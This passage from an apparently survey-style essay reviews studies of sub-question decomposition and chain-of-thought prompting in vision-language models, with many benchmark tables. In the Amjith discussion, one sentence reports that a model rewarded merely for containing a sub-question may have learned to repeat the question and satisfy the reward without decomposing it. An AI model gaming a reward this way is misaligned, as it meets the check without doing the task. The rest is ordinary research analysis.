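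That threshold is also the one that gave the best score on the questions being tested. Since one option is to split no questions, the best score can hardly ever be lower than the score without splitting. Someone using the rule on new questions would have to set the threshold in advance and should expect a smaller gain. However, Khan and colleagues show that a wide range of thresholds helped on each dataset, so the improvement didn't depend on finding one exact value.

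The largest gains are the hardest to attribute to splitting the questions. On two other sets of medical questions, PathVQA and VQA-Rad, accuracy rose by more than 20 points from starting scores of about 5%. The rule split 99% of these questions, so it was barely selective. Which model wrote the sub-questions also made little difference. On PathVQA, accuracy rose by 23.4 points with sub-questions from an 80-million-parameter language model that couldn't see the images, and by 20.9 points with BLIP-2's own. BLIP-2 may have been giving answers in an unusable form until the extra text showed it what a short answer looks like.

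Khan and colleagues saw a similar result on Winoground, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about whether a caption fits an image. BLIP-2 scored 46.5%, slightly worse than guessing. With sub-questions from a 250-million-parameter language model, it scored 68.6%, although many of the sub-questions from the smallest models were gibberish. BLIP-2's own sub-questions brought no gain. Scores can evidently rise a lot after questions are split, for reasons unrelated to the subproblems being easier.

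### A separate call for each sub-question

Around the same time, other researchers used language models to break down visual questions by writing programs. In ViperGPT, a language model writes Python code that calls other models, including BLIP-2, to analyse the image. To count the black cats in a picture, the program would call one model to find the cats and another to check each cat's colour, then count the black ones.

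In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) asked how much of ViperGPT's success came from decomposing questions. Their baseline was BLIP-2, which can answer visual questions on its own. ViperGPT's published scores on GQA and OK-VQA averaged 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2's, but its developers had picked a different set of modules for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the same full set every time, it scored an average of 0.8 points below BLIP-2. They didn't have the original prompts for each task, so different prompts may account for part of the drop.

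They also built a version that splits questions in plain language, which they call successive prompting. Apart from Dang and colleagues' method, it is the closest in this section to least-to-most prompting. A version of GPT-3 writes a sub-question, BLIP-2 answers it from the image, and GPT-3 uses the answer to write the next one. When GPT-3 has enough information, it answers the original question. The prompt contains three worked examples for each benchmark. In least-to-most prompting, one model lists all the subproblems at the start and then solves them itself.

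To compare code and plain language fairly, Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT only one module, BLIP-2. A language model judged the open-ended answers in the table, because the usual word matching would mark "riding a horse" wrong when the reference answer is "horseback riding".

| Benchmark | BLIP-2 alone (%) | Split with code (%) | Split in plain language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, open answers | 64.8 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
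| GQA, open answers | 51.1 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| OK-VQA, open answers | 59.5 | 53.8 | 45.1 |
| A-OKVQA, open answers | 63.5 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

Splitting questions in plain language lowered scores by 3 to 14 points on open-ended questions, but raised them on multiple-choice questions by 37 points on A-OKVQA and 28 on ScienceQA. These gains are misleading because BLIP-2 was bad at choosing options, and in successive prompting GPT-3 makes the choice. In the two A-OKVQA rows, BLIP-2 answered 63.5% of the questions correctly without options but chose the right option only 26.2% of the time, which is about chance with four options. On ScienceQA, GPT-3 also uses its own knowledge of school science.

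One published example shows a difference between good and bad splitting. A man in the picture is carrying a dog, and the question is which part of its body the animal would use in the game played with the items he is holding. ViperGPT's program used its sub-question on the easy part, identifying the animal, then put "dog" into the otherwise unchanged question and passed it to BLIP-2, which answered "tail". GPT-3 wrote a sub-question in plain language about what the man was doing with the dog, received the answer that they were playing frisbee, and answered "the dog's mouth".

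Worked examples did not always help either. Examples from each benchmark raised the scores of the BLIP-2-only version of ViperGPT by an average of two points on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, the kind of task Khandelwal and colleagues think ViperGPT was designed for. On A-OKVQA's open questions, the examples lowered its score from 57.8% to 47.2%.

A more recent test, on video, used a single model newer than BLIP-2 and GPT-3. In *Know-Show*, Sugandhika, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,500 questions about 750 videos. To answer them, a model must find people, objects or actions and identify when they appear. One question asks for the location of the refrigerator as a person begins to open it. The model must give a rectangle and a time, and gets credit only if both are close enough.

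One test compared three prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no instruction to reason, one included an instruction to think step by step, and one replaced each question with a sequence of sub-questions.

| Task | No instruction to reason (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Sub-questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a person | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Locating an object | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Locating a person and an object | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
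| Locating hands and an object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordering and timing actions | 16.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

Sugandhika and colleagues conclude that neither prompt brings a consistent improvement. The sub-question prompt took 20.8 seconds per question, compared with 9.1 for the plain prompt. The first four tasks are a weak test of prompting, because the model fails almost all of their questions with every prompt. Each task has 500 questions, so even the gain in locating people is only about a dozen questions.

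The chain-of-thought column may not measure reasoning. That prompt told the model to reason in a scratch area, leave the reasoning out of the final output, and reply with a single line of data. The model took 9.2 seconds per question, almost the same as with the plain prompt, and in the example the paper prints, Qwen2.5-VL wrote no reasoning. The sub-questions, by contrast, did make the model do more work.

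The sub-questions also changed the model's answers on the last task, where it had to say which of several actions starts first and when. With sub-questions, it picked the right action 61.2% of the time, up from 50.5%, but its average timing error rose from 6.4 to 13.3 seconds. An answer counted only if the action was right and the time was within two seconds, so the combined score fell.

### Training models to split questions

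Training might help a model that splits questions badly when prompted. In *From the Least to the Most*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B as what they call a least-to-most visual reasoner. At each step, the model writes a sub-question and picks one of four tools to answer it. One tool draws a box around an object, another highlights every object of a given kind, and a third reads text. The fourth passes the image and the question to a second vision-language model, which gives the final answer. If the box around an object is small, the program first enlarges that part of the image.

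Cheng and colleagues had no suitable training data, so they made 50,000 examples by working backwards from sub-questions to a hard question. A program found the objects in a photograph and linked several of them in a chain. A language model wrote a sub-question for each link, and another combined the sub-questions into one hard question. The correct way to split that question was therefore already known, so no model had to split hard questions before it had learned how.

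The reasoner raised the scores of all four models it was paired with. The table below shows the results for LLaVA with 13 billion parameters. In the middle column, an untrained Llama-3-8B split the questions and called similar tools after seeing a few examples.

| Benchmark | LLaVA alone (%) | With tools and an untrained splitter (%) | With the trained reasoner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 57.0 | 54.2 | 60.7 |
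| TextVQA | 57.0 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| TallyQA, simple counting | 70.3 | 77.0 | 80.3 |
| TallyQA, complex counting | 29.7 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

The reasoner added 39 points on complex counting, the largest gain in the paper, but the untrained splitter with tools had already added 32. Most of the gain came from the tools. When Cheng and colleagues removed the highlighting tool from a system using the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, accuracy on complex counting fell from 57.8% to 38.5%, about the same as InstructBLIP's score alone. Training mattered more on GQA, which asks about relations between objects, because the untrained splitter made LLaVA worse there and the trained one improved it.

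The reasoner made almost no difference on MMMU's college-level exam questions. The smaller InstructBLIP's score went from 22.4% to 22.5%, and the larger one's from 18.8% to 18.2%. Cheng and colleagues explain that these questions need knowledge the reasoner doesn't supply. They also checked 100 wrong answers from the other benchmarks. In 39, the reasoner had picked the wrong tool or given it the wrong instructions, and in 42 the second model had failed at the final step.

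They also turned the 50,000 examples into plain sequences of steps and trained Qwen-VL on them, so that one model did everything. Its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 68.4% on complex counting and from 58.0% to 61.7% on GQA. It is unclear how much of this gain came from learning to split questions, because there was no comparison with a model trained on the same images and questions without the sub-questions.

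Amjith made that comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (June 2026). Amjith trained two versions with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question eight times and the program adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. In one version, an attempt succeeded if the final answer was right. In the other, it also had to contain at least one sub-question with an answer. The model never saw examples of how to split a question. Both versions used the same 10,000 questions and settings, and trained for about 7,000 steps.

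Amjith trained one pair of models on A-OKVQA and another on CLEVR's computer-generated scenes. Each score below comes from 500 questions.

| Training | Prompt in the test | A-OKVQA (%) | CLEVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct answer | 46.8 | 97.4 |
| A-OKVQA, direct answers | Direct answer | 51.6 | 98.6 |
| A-OKVQA, sub-questions | Sub-questions | 52.2 | 81.0 |
| A-OKVQA, sub-questions | Direct answer | 47.8 | 97.6 |
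| CLEVR, direct answers | Direct answer | 47.0 | 98.4 |
| CLEVR, sub-questions | Sub-questions | 49.4 | 97.2 |
| CLEVR, sub-questions | Direct answer | 47.4 | 98.6 |

Training on A-OKVQA raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.6% without sub-questions and to 52.2% with them. The 0.6-point difference is three questions out of 500, far too small to show that sub-questions help. Amjith likewise attributes most of the improvement to reinforcement learning. Similarly, in DDCoT, adding sub-questions to the training explanations raised a small model's score by half a point.

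The harm from splitting was much clearer. The model that had learned to write sub-questions on A-OKVQA scored 97.6% on CLEVR when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions. It got 83 fewer of the 500 questions right, though the direct score shows that it could still see and understand the scenes. Amjith calls this a "format tax" on questions such as "What color is the large metallic sphere?" that can be answered in one look.

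How much a model's score drops when it writes sub-questions depends on its training. The model trained on CLEVR lost only 1.4 points on that benchmark. Its sub-questions often just repeated the original question. The reward required a sub-question to be present but ignored its quality, so the model may have learned to meet that requirement without breaking the question down.

Splitting questions changed many more answers on A-OKVQA than the difference in total scores shows. The model with sub-questions got 69 questions right that the untrained model missed, and missed 42 that the untrained model got right. It did better on counting and identifying materials, and worse on colours, activities and spatial relations. Amjith found that in many of the failures, a sub-answer named the right thing but the final answer used different wording, which the scoring program rejected. Part of the loss therefore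 comes from answer extraction.

Sub-questions may have helped the model apply what it learned on CLEVR to photographs. After training on CLEVR, it scored 49.4% on A-OKVQA with sub-questions, while the version trained on direct answers scored 47.0%. Amjith takes this as evidence that splitting questions is a general skill. But the gap is 12 questions out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

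The results table has no row for the untrained model with the sub-question prompt, so it doesn't show what the prompt can elicit without training.

### Least-to-most prompting as first defined

Dang and colleagues came closest to testing the original method on images, but they used a 2023 model and only two examples. The Olympiad test used much stronger models but only broke problems down, without following the rest of the method. Khandelwal and colleagues used worked examples and separate calls, but split the work between a model that couldn't process images and another that reasoned poorly. None of these studies shows how the full method would affect a recent vision-language model's performance.

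None of these tests focused on questions that need more steps than the examples in the prompt, where least-to-most prompting had its largest advantage on text. Most questions in A-OKVQA and VQAv2 need only a step or two after the model has recognised what is in the picture. Olympiad problems need many steps, but they have no regular structure that a model could learn to break down from a few examples.

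The puzzle in which rot spreads across a grid of kiwis would suit the method better. The subproblems are obvious (which fruit are rotten after one minute, after two, and so on), and each uses the answer to the one before. An evaluator could write examples in which the rot takes two minutes to spread and test the model on grids where it takes eight. Comparing the results with those from a chain-of-thought prompt that uses the same example grids would show whether splitting the problem helped. Repeating the test with the correct starting grid described in words in both prompts would separate mistakes in reading the picture from mistakes in working out how the rot spreads.

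## Experiments on why written steps help or harm

Simple arithmetic shows how written steps could lower a score. As an illustration, suppose that a question requires k readings of an image, that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single wrong reading spoils the answer. A written chain of steps is then right at most pᵏ of the time, since the reasoning after the readings can also fail. If direct answering is right with probability d, the steps pay only when

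pᵏ > d

If the chain needs four readings and direct accuracy is 60%, the accuracy of each reading, p, has to exceed about 88% for the chain to do better than a direct answer. The chain could reach 81% accuracy if p is 95%, but only 41% if p is 80%.

Real models break these assumptions. A model may notice that two readings conflict and correct one of them, which raises the chain's accuracy above pᵏ. Not every reading has to be correct, either. For example, a model can misjudge the heights of two bars and still identify the taller one. A direct answer also usually depends on the same readings as the chain. In the earlier chart example, a model that outputs "15" at once still needs the heights of the three bars. If it used the same readings with the same accuracy, writing them down would not lower its accuracy. The arithmetic therefore explains a loss only if writing makes the readings worse,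 or if direct answers rely on something else, such as the wording of the question.

### Medical images

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used medical images to look for the cause, because the decisive detail in them is often faint. They compared direct answering with zero-shot chain-of-thought on two medical models (Lingshu and Hulu-Med) and five general ones, and averaged the scores over five benchmarks (PathVQA, SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA).

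| Model | Direct answering (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 59.1 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2 | 58.2 | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4 | 62.1 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 67.0 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5 | 46.2 | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4 | 57.0 | −1.4 |

All seven averages fell, as did 34 of the 35 individual scores; the other rose by less than a tenth of a point. More than half of Gemini's loss came from PMC-VQA, where its score fell from 55.5% to 41.3%.

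The direct prompt specifies "a single word or phrase", while the other requires step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. For the open-ended questions, a short phrase is more likely to match a short reference answer, so part of the loss could come from the form of the answers.

Wu and colleagues explain the loss by dividing the process into three stages. The embedding stage produces the visual tokens. In the verbalising stage, the model describes what it sees. In the reasoning stage, it works from that description towards an answer. If V stands for the visual tokens, Q for the question, D for the description and R for the reasoning, then

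p(D, R | V, Q) = p(D | V, Q) × p(R | V, Q, D)

A vague or false description D affects everything that follows. But the second factor also depends on the image V, so the model could still check the description against the image. Experiments can test whether it does.

Wu and colleagues blurred the images in OmniMedVQA by increasing amounts and found that the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B fell much faster with chain-of-thought than with direct answering. The same happened when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They call the smaller drop with direct answering "pseudo-robustness", because a model that still scores well on a black image must be getting its answers from the text. Reliance on the text may also explain some of direct answering's lead on the intact images.

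In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of missing images. They replaced the images in 13 spatial benchmarks with plain grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but 43.4% when it reasoned first. Given a blank image, ViGoRL, a related model with extra training in reasoning, described a cave entrance "at the bottom of the image" below some trees and gave coordinates for both. The two findings are compatible. A model that has to describe a picture when there is nothing to see may invent details, and these can lead to a worse answer than guessing from the question's wording.

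Wu and colleagues then tried to fix the description stage with two kinds of hint: the coordinates of the relevant region, and a description of the image written by an expert-level model. They tested the hints mainly on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks that supplies regions.

| Model | Direct, no hints (%) | Chain-of-thought, no hints (%) | Direct, both hints (%) | Chain-of-thought, both hints (%) |
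|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

The hints restored the accuracy of chain-of-thought in three of the four models. Wu and colleagues describe this as reversing the order of chain-of-thought and direct answering, but the leads are 0.2 points or less, so the methods are level. An expert description may also contain the answer, in which case both methods would approach the same maximum score whatever the original problem was. The region hint is harder to dismiss because, on its own, it raised InternVL3's score by 7.0 points with chain-of-thought and 4.3 with direct answering, although the visual tokens were unchanged. The model evidently had not been using all the useful detail in those tokens, unless the coordinates revealed some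 answers. Wrong hints sharply lowered the accuracy of chain-of-thought.

Wu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helped Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks. One of them was CV-Bench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B lost accuracy in the comparison described earlier. Kancheti and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy there, falling from 77.2% to 75.9% on two-dimensional questions and from 83.8% to 76.1% on three-dimensional ones. The results may conflict because Qwen3-VL is a newer model, or because of the prompts. Asking for a word or phrase is an odd way to pose a multiple-choice question and could have lowered the direct score.

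### Replacing the image with a description

An older experiment, in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan, 2024), used computer-generated scenes from CLEVR and PTR, which come with a complete record of the objects. The researchers gave BLIP-2 the image, and gave Flan-T5, the language model inside BLIP-2, the record as text so that it didn't need vision. The record listed each object's colour, shape, size and position, and which objects were to its left or right.

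Flan-T5 did better with the text description than BLIP-2 did with the image, by about 6 or 7 points on CLEVR and 17 or 18 on PTR, whose objects have many parts. GPT-4 with the description beat GPT-4V with the image by about 17 points on CLEVR. With neither image nor description, accuracy was close to chance (36.85% on CLEVR, where chance was 36.86%), so the models had not memorised the answers. Visual detail was a bottleneck for the models of that time, though the description also spelled out the spatial relations, which left the models less reasoning to do.

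Nagar and colleagues tested chain-of-thought on language models given a perfect text description of each image. It helped only the largest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only slightly, while the smaller ones did worse. Errors in perceiving the image can't explain those losses, because the models worked from the description. GPT-3.5-Turbo's clearest gains were in counting on CLEVR and arithmetic on PTR. Jin and colleagues found that written steps hurt counting when models had to find the objects in an image, so the harm there probably arises in listing the objects rather than in adding them up. However, the two studies used very different models.

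### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Steps can also fail to help because the model already has an answer before it writes them. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures this in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma families. At each point in the written reasoning, a program adds "Therefore the answer is" and records the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is high from the start, the model had its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

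Smaller models settled on an answer earlier. On ChartQA, InternVL3.5 scored 0.89 for early commitment with 4 billion parameters and 0.24 with 8 billion. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 0.94 with 3 billion parameters and 0.77 with 7 billion. In one ChartQA example, the smallest Qwen model was already highly confident before it generated any text.

This measure tracks the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a high value means that the model was right early. That is consistent with the steps being unnecessary, but it doesn't explain how they turned a right answer into a wrong one.

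The paper also trains models to delay commitment, which comes closer to a causal test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 84.2% on CLEVR after ordinary training on written explanations. Adding a penalty for early commitment did little by itself, raising the score to 84.7%. A reward for attention to the image raised it to 85.6%, and the two together raised it to 86.5%. On ChartQA, all six models still scored 0.3 to 3.1 points higher with direct answering after the full training.

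Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Early reasoning raised accuracy, which then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual perception, further reasoning lowered it by more than two points from its peak.

GPT-5 attributed 55% of the errors made by one of the models, Vision-R1, to perception and 33% to logic. Tian and colleagues count an error as recoverable if stopping at some earlier point would have given the right answer. Many perception errors met this test, but the test is generous because a model that switches between answers has several chances to be right.

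### Using what the model has seen or drawn

A model can describe an image correctly and still not use the description in its answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. They counted a reply as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant. The table shows the share of correct replies on photographs from the COCO collection.

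| Model | Plain question (%) | Told to list the candidates (%) | Candidates marked in the image (%) | Marked, with instructions to inspect, judge and decide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |

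Marking the cars made little difference to four of the models, so their errors did not come from failing to detect the cars. Even after listing several cars, these models often named one colour. The three-part instruction corrected most of these errors, and the models still answered directly when there was only one candidate.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but do not act on it. A simpler explanation is that the instruction may have given the models the scoring rule rather than a better way to reason. Its "decide" step lets the model answer, list the candidates or ask for clarification. The plain question gives no hint that asking for clarification would count as correct, and someone who asks for the colour of "the car" seems to want one colour.

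Their other experiments support this reading. In one, models had to identify the stage an activity had reached, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. Across four kinds of activity, the average score was 40.3% with a plain prompt, 40.8% with a general three-step prompt and 46.6% with the best chain-of-thought prompt. It rose to 73.4% when the prompt described the exact distinction needed to classify the image, but choosing that prompt requires knowing the label in advance. Prompts that described the wrong distinction scored lower than the general prompt.

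*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing preserves visual information better than writing, using 1,200 problems ranging from geometry to robot manipulation. The set excluded problems that a model could usually solve from a caption alone. In the first of four conditions, the model reasoned in text. In the second, it also planned visual actions, such as drawing a line or marking an object, but no program carried them out. In the third, a separate program made the drawing and returned the new image. In the fourth, the program returned a plausible but wrong drawing.

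| Model | Text only (%) | Planned actions (%) | Actual drawings (%) | Wrong drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Drawings brought no overall benefit and cut GPT-5.5's geometry score from 81% to 46%. The planned actions were nearly always relevant (average ratings of at least 0.96 out of 1), but the drawings were often inaccurate (about 0.6). The models still relied on the drawings. On questions that combine several relations in a three-dimensional scene, o3 scored 59% with the actual drawings and 35% with the wrong ones. Like a written step, a drawing can therefore influence the answer without improving it. Yan and colleagues did not test direct answering, so their results don't show whether reasoning in text helped.

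### Several questions about one image

*Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on up to 16 questions about a photograph, asked either one at a time or all in one prompt. This resembles least-to-most prompting, though the questions were independent of one another.

Asking the questions together changed overall accuracy by between −12.0 and +6.3 points. Every model corrected 15% to 30% of the answers it had got wrong when the questions were asked alone. Models also got wrong some questions they had answered correctly alone, from about 5% of them in strong models to 31% in weak ones. Some of the corrections did not depend on the shared image, since models corrected 15.7% of their wrong answers when the preceding questions were unrelated text problems, compared with 22.3% when they were about the same photograph.

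To find out where the extra corrections came from, Guo and colleagues changed the attention mechanism in 14 of the models so that the tokens of earlier questions could no longer attend to the image. Later questions could still attend to both the image and the earlier text. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.8 points overall. The models apparently gather visual information while reading an earlier question, which helps them find what a later question asks about. In another test, hiding the other questions while the model wrote each answer reduced the number of spoiled answers.

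This is only indirect evidence about sub-questions, because Guo and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and no question needed the answer to another. But it suggests that a list of subproblems could help a model look in the right places before it has answered any of them. Khan and colleagues' results with BLIP-2 fit this idea, since a human-written sub-question helped as much without an answer as with the model's own answer.

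### Tests of the rival explanations

These experiments leave four main explanations for the harm: the model has lost visual detail, its attention drifts to the text, the steps are unnecessary, or the model gives its answer in the wrong form. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested most of these explanations on the same models. Its two-option questions concern spatial relations, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front.

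Answer format was not the main reason chain-of-thought lowered accuracy in Zhang's tests. Zhang's program compared the probabilities of the two option letters instead of searching the model's text for an answer, yet chain-of-thought still lowered accuracy significantly in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Zhang also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. When the filler ran straight into the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points from format alone. When the filler was in a separate turn, all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Putting the real reasoning in a separate turn improved scores almost not at all.

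The losses depend partly on the choice of images. The test included 500 artificial scenes in which the front shape was always larger, so a model could answer directly from size alone. Without those scenes, only three of the eight models lost accuracy significantly, and one gained.

Several studies report that attention to the image fades as the text grows. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes a marked drop after about 20% of the tokens, and *Remember-R1* (2026) finds a decline even in a model trained to prevent it. But Jin and colleagues' results showed that the image's share of attention falls partly because the text gets longer. Showing the image again is a better test of whether fading attention does harm. Tian and colleagues gained about 1.5 points by showing it four times during long reasoning, while Zhang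 gained at most 0.8 by showing it after short reasoning. Fading attention may matter somewhat in long chains, but it explains little of the loss in short ones.

The models still had the necessary detail. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models at the moment they wrote that one shape was in front of another. It recovered the true order with 88% to 93% accuracy, even after allowing for what the model was writing. The shapes were large and plain, though, and the encoder may lose something fainter, such as a faint lesion in a scan.

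The content of the written steps mattered most. Zhang took the reasoning that seven models had written about 151 photographs, removed the conclusion, and mirrored the photographs so that left became right. When answering directly, the models usually changed their answers to match the mirrored photographs, averaging 69.6 on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image and 0 means it ignores the image. With their earlier reasoning in the prompt, they averaged 3.4. In the 125 cases where the written relation was false for the original photograph, the models never used the image to correct it.

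As Zhang points out, it is sensible for a model to follow its own reasoning, so the harm must come from errors in what it writes. On three sets of overlapping shapes, chain-of-thought made 3,014 right answers wrong and corrected 2,502 wrong ones. In 57% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the last relation the model wrote was false. In 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, often because the question stated the relation in reverse. In the remaining 20%, the model stated no relation. When Zhang replaced the first written claim with the true one, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly.

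This gives a reason why a written reading could be worse than a silent one, which the arithmetic at the start of the section did not. It also predicts that steps should help when a model writes the correct relation more often than it gives the correct direct answer. On composite photographs of everyday objects, InternVL3-8B wrote the correct relation 68.7% of the time, against 74.6% for its direct answers to the same questions, and chain-of-thought lowered its score by 4.9 points. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the correct relation 81.0% of the time, against 79.8% for its direct answers, and gained 1.4 points. The score changed in the predicted direction for all eight models tested.

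*Explaining what makes M-CoT matter in complex multimodal reasoning tasks*, a Utrecht University thesis, reached a similar conclusion from a case in which written reasoning helped. The reasoning raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on ScienceQA by 10.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 14.9% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The gain depended on whether the reasoning was relevant and valid, and the models seemed to rely on its conclusion.

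Unnecessary steps still explain part of the harm. When the answer is visible in the image, describing the scene first doesn't help, and each description can introduce an error. But the filler test shows that extra text does little harm unless it contains claims about the image.

The strongest recent models mostly avoid this problem. Zhang found that chain-of-thought did not hurt any of six closed models, which were about as accurate when writing relations as when answering directly. When the image contradicted their earlier reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 followed the image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with reasoning turned off, followed the text, as the open models did. Claude and GPT-6 Astra reasoned further before giving their final answers, which may be when they checked the image again.

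## Benchmark scores published by model developers

Most of the studies so far compare prompts on the same model. Model developers also publish multimodal scores, usually in tables that compare a new model with its rivals. The prompt, the number of replies per question, the amount of reasoning and the tools may all differ between columns. The tables are therefore observational evidence, and a difference in score has several possible causes.

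Let S(A, s) be the score of model A under setting s. If a developer tests its own model A under setting s and sets the result beside a rival B under setting t, then

S(A, s) − S(B, t) = [S(A, s) − S(A, t)] + [S(A, t) − S(B, t)]

The first bracket is the effect of the setting on model A's score, and the second is the difference between the two models' scores under the same setting. A reader can separate the two only if the developer also publishes S(A, t), model A's score under the rival's setting.

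### One answer or a vote over 32

Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% on MMMU with one answer per question and 62.4% when the most common of 32 answers counted. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one answer. Google described the 62.4% result as an advance of more than five points on the previous best. Voting accounts for 3.0 points of the 5.6-point difference, and the model for the other 2.6.

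A vote over several answers helps when the model picks the right option more often than any other. For example, if it picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, the right option will usually win a vote over 32 answers. Voting is a form of elicitation, and someone who asks the question only once gets the lower accuracy of 40%. If the model picks a wrong option most often, voting makes an error more likely.

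Google reported that, with a vote over several answers per question, Gemini Ultra beat the previous best in five of MMMU's six disciplines. When each model gave only one answer per question, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4V in four, because its business score fell from 62.7% to 56.7%, below GPT-4V's 59.3%. On MMLU, a text benchmark, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% when Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question, but trailed it by 83.7% to 86.4% with five examples in the prompt.

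### The higher score from two prompts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* that their model, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 70.1% on MMMU with zero-shot chain-of-thought, 3.7 points more than it scored with direct answering. This is close to the average gain of 2.9 points that Jin and colleagues found on college-level examinations.

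Chen and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason, but it also tells the model to put its answer in a box on the last line, to guess if it is unsure, and to "avoid repeating steps indefinitely". Any of these extra instructions could raise the score without improving the reasoning. For example, a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens never gives an answer, so discouraging repetition could raise its score. Chen and colleagues also note that most open models of the time did worse with chain-of-thought. They attribute their own model's gain largely to stricter filtering of its training data, which removed repetitive examples.

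For MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the main results table contains only the higher of each InternVL2.5 model's two scores, as in Yue and colleagues' main results. Picking the higher of two noisy scores biases the result slightly upwards, and the table doesn't show which prompt produced the scores of the smaller models.

### Qwen3-VL with and without training to reason

In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team compared instruct and thinking versions of the model at six sizes instead of comparing prompts. In OMIBench, these two kinds of model differed by about 10 points on Olympiad problems. The table shows the thinking version's score minus the instruct version's, in percentage points. ODinW-13 tests object detection and is scored by mean average precision.

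| Parameters (billions) | MATH-Vision | MUIRBench (several images) | CountBench (counting) | OCRBench (reading text) | ODinW-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +14.3 | +20.7 | −4.3 | −6.6 | −7.4 |
| 4 | +8.4 | +11.2 | +4.5 | −7.3 | −8.8 |
| 8 | +8.8 | +12.4 | +11.0 | −7.7 | −4.9 |
| 30 | +5.5 | +14.7 | +0.2 | −6.4 | −5.2 |
| 32 | +6.8 | +7.5 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| 235 | +8.1 | +7.1 | +0.7 | −4.5 | −5.4 |

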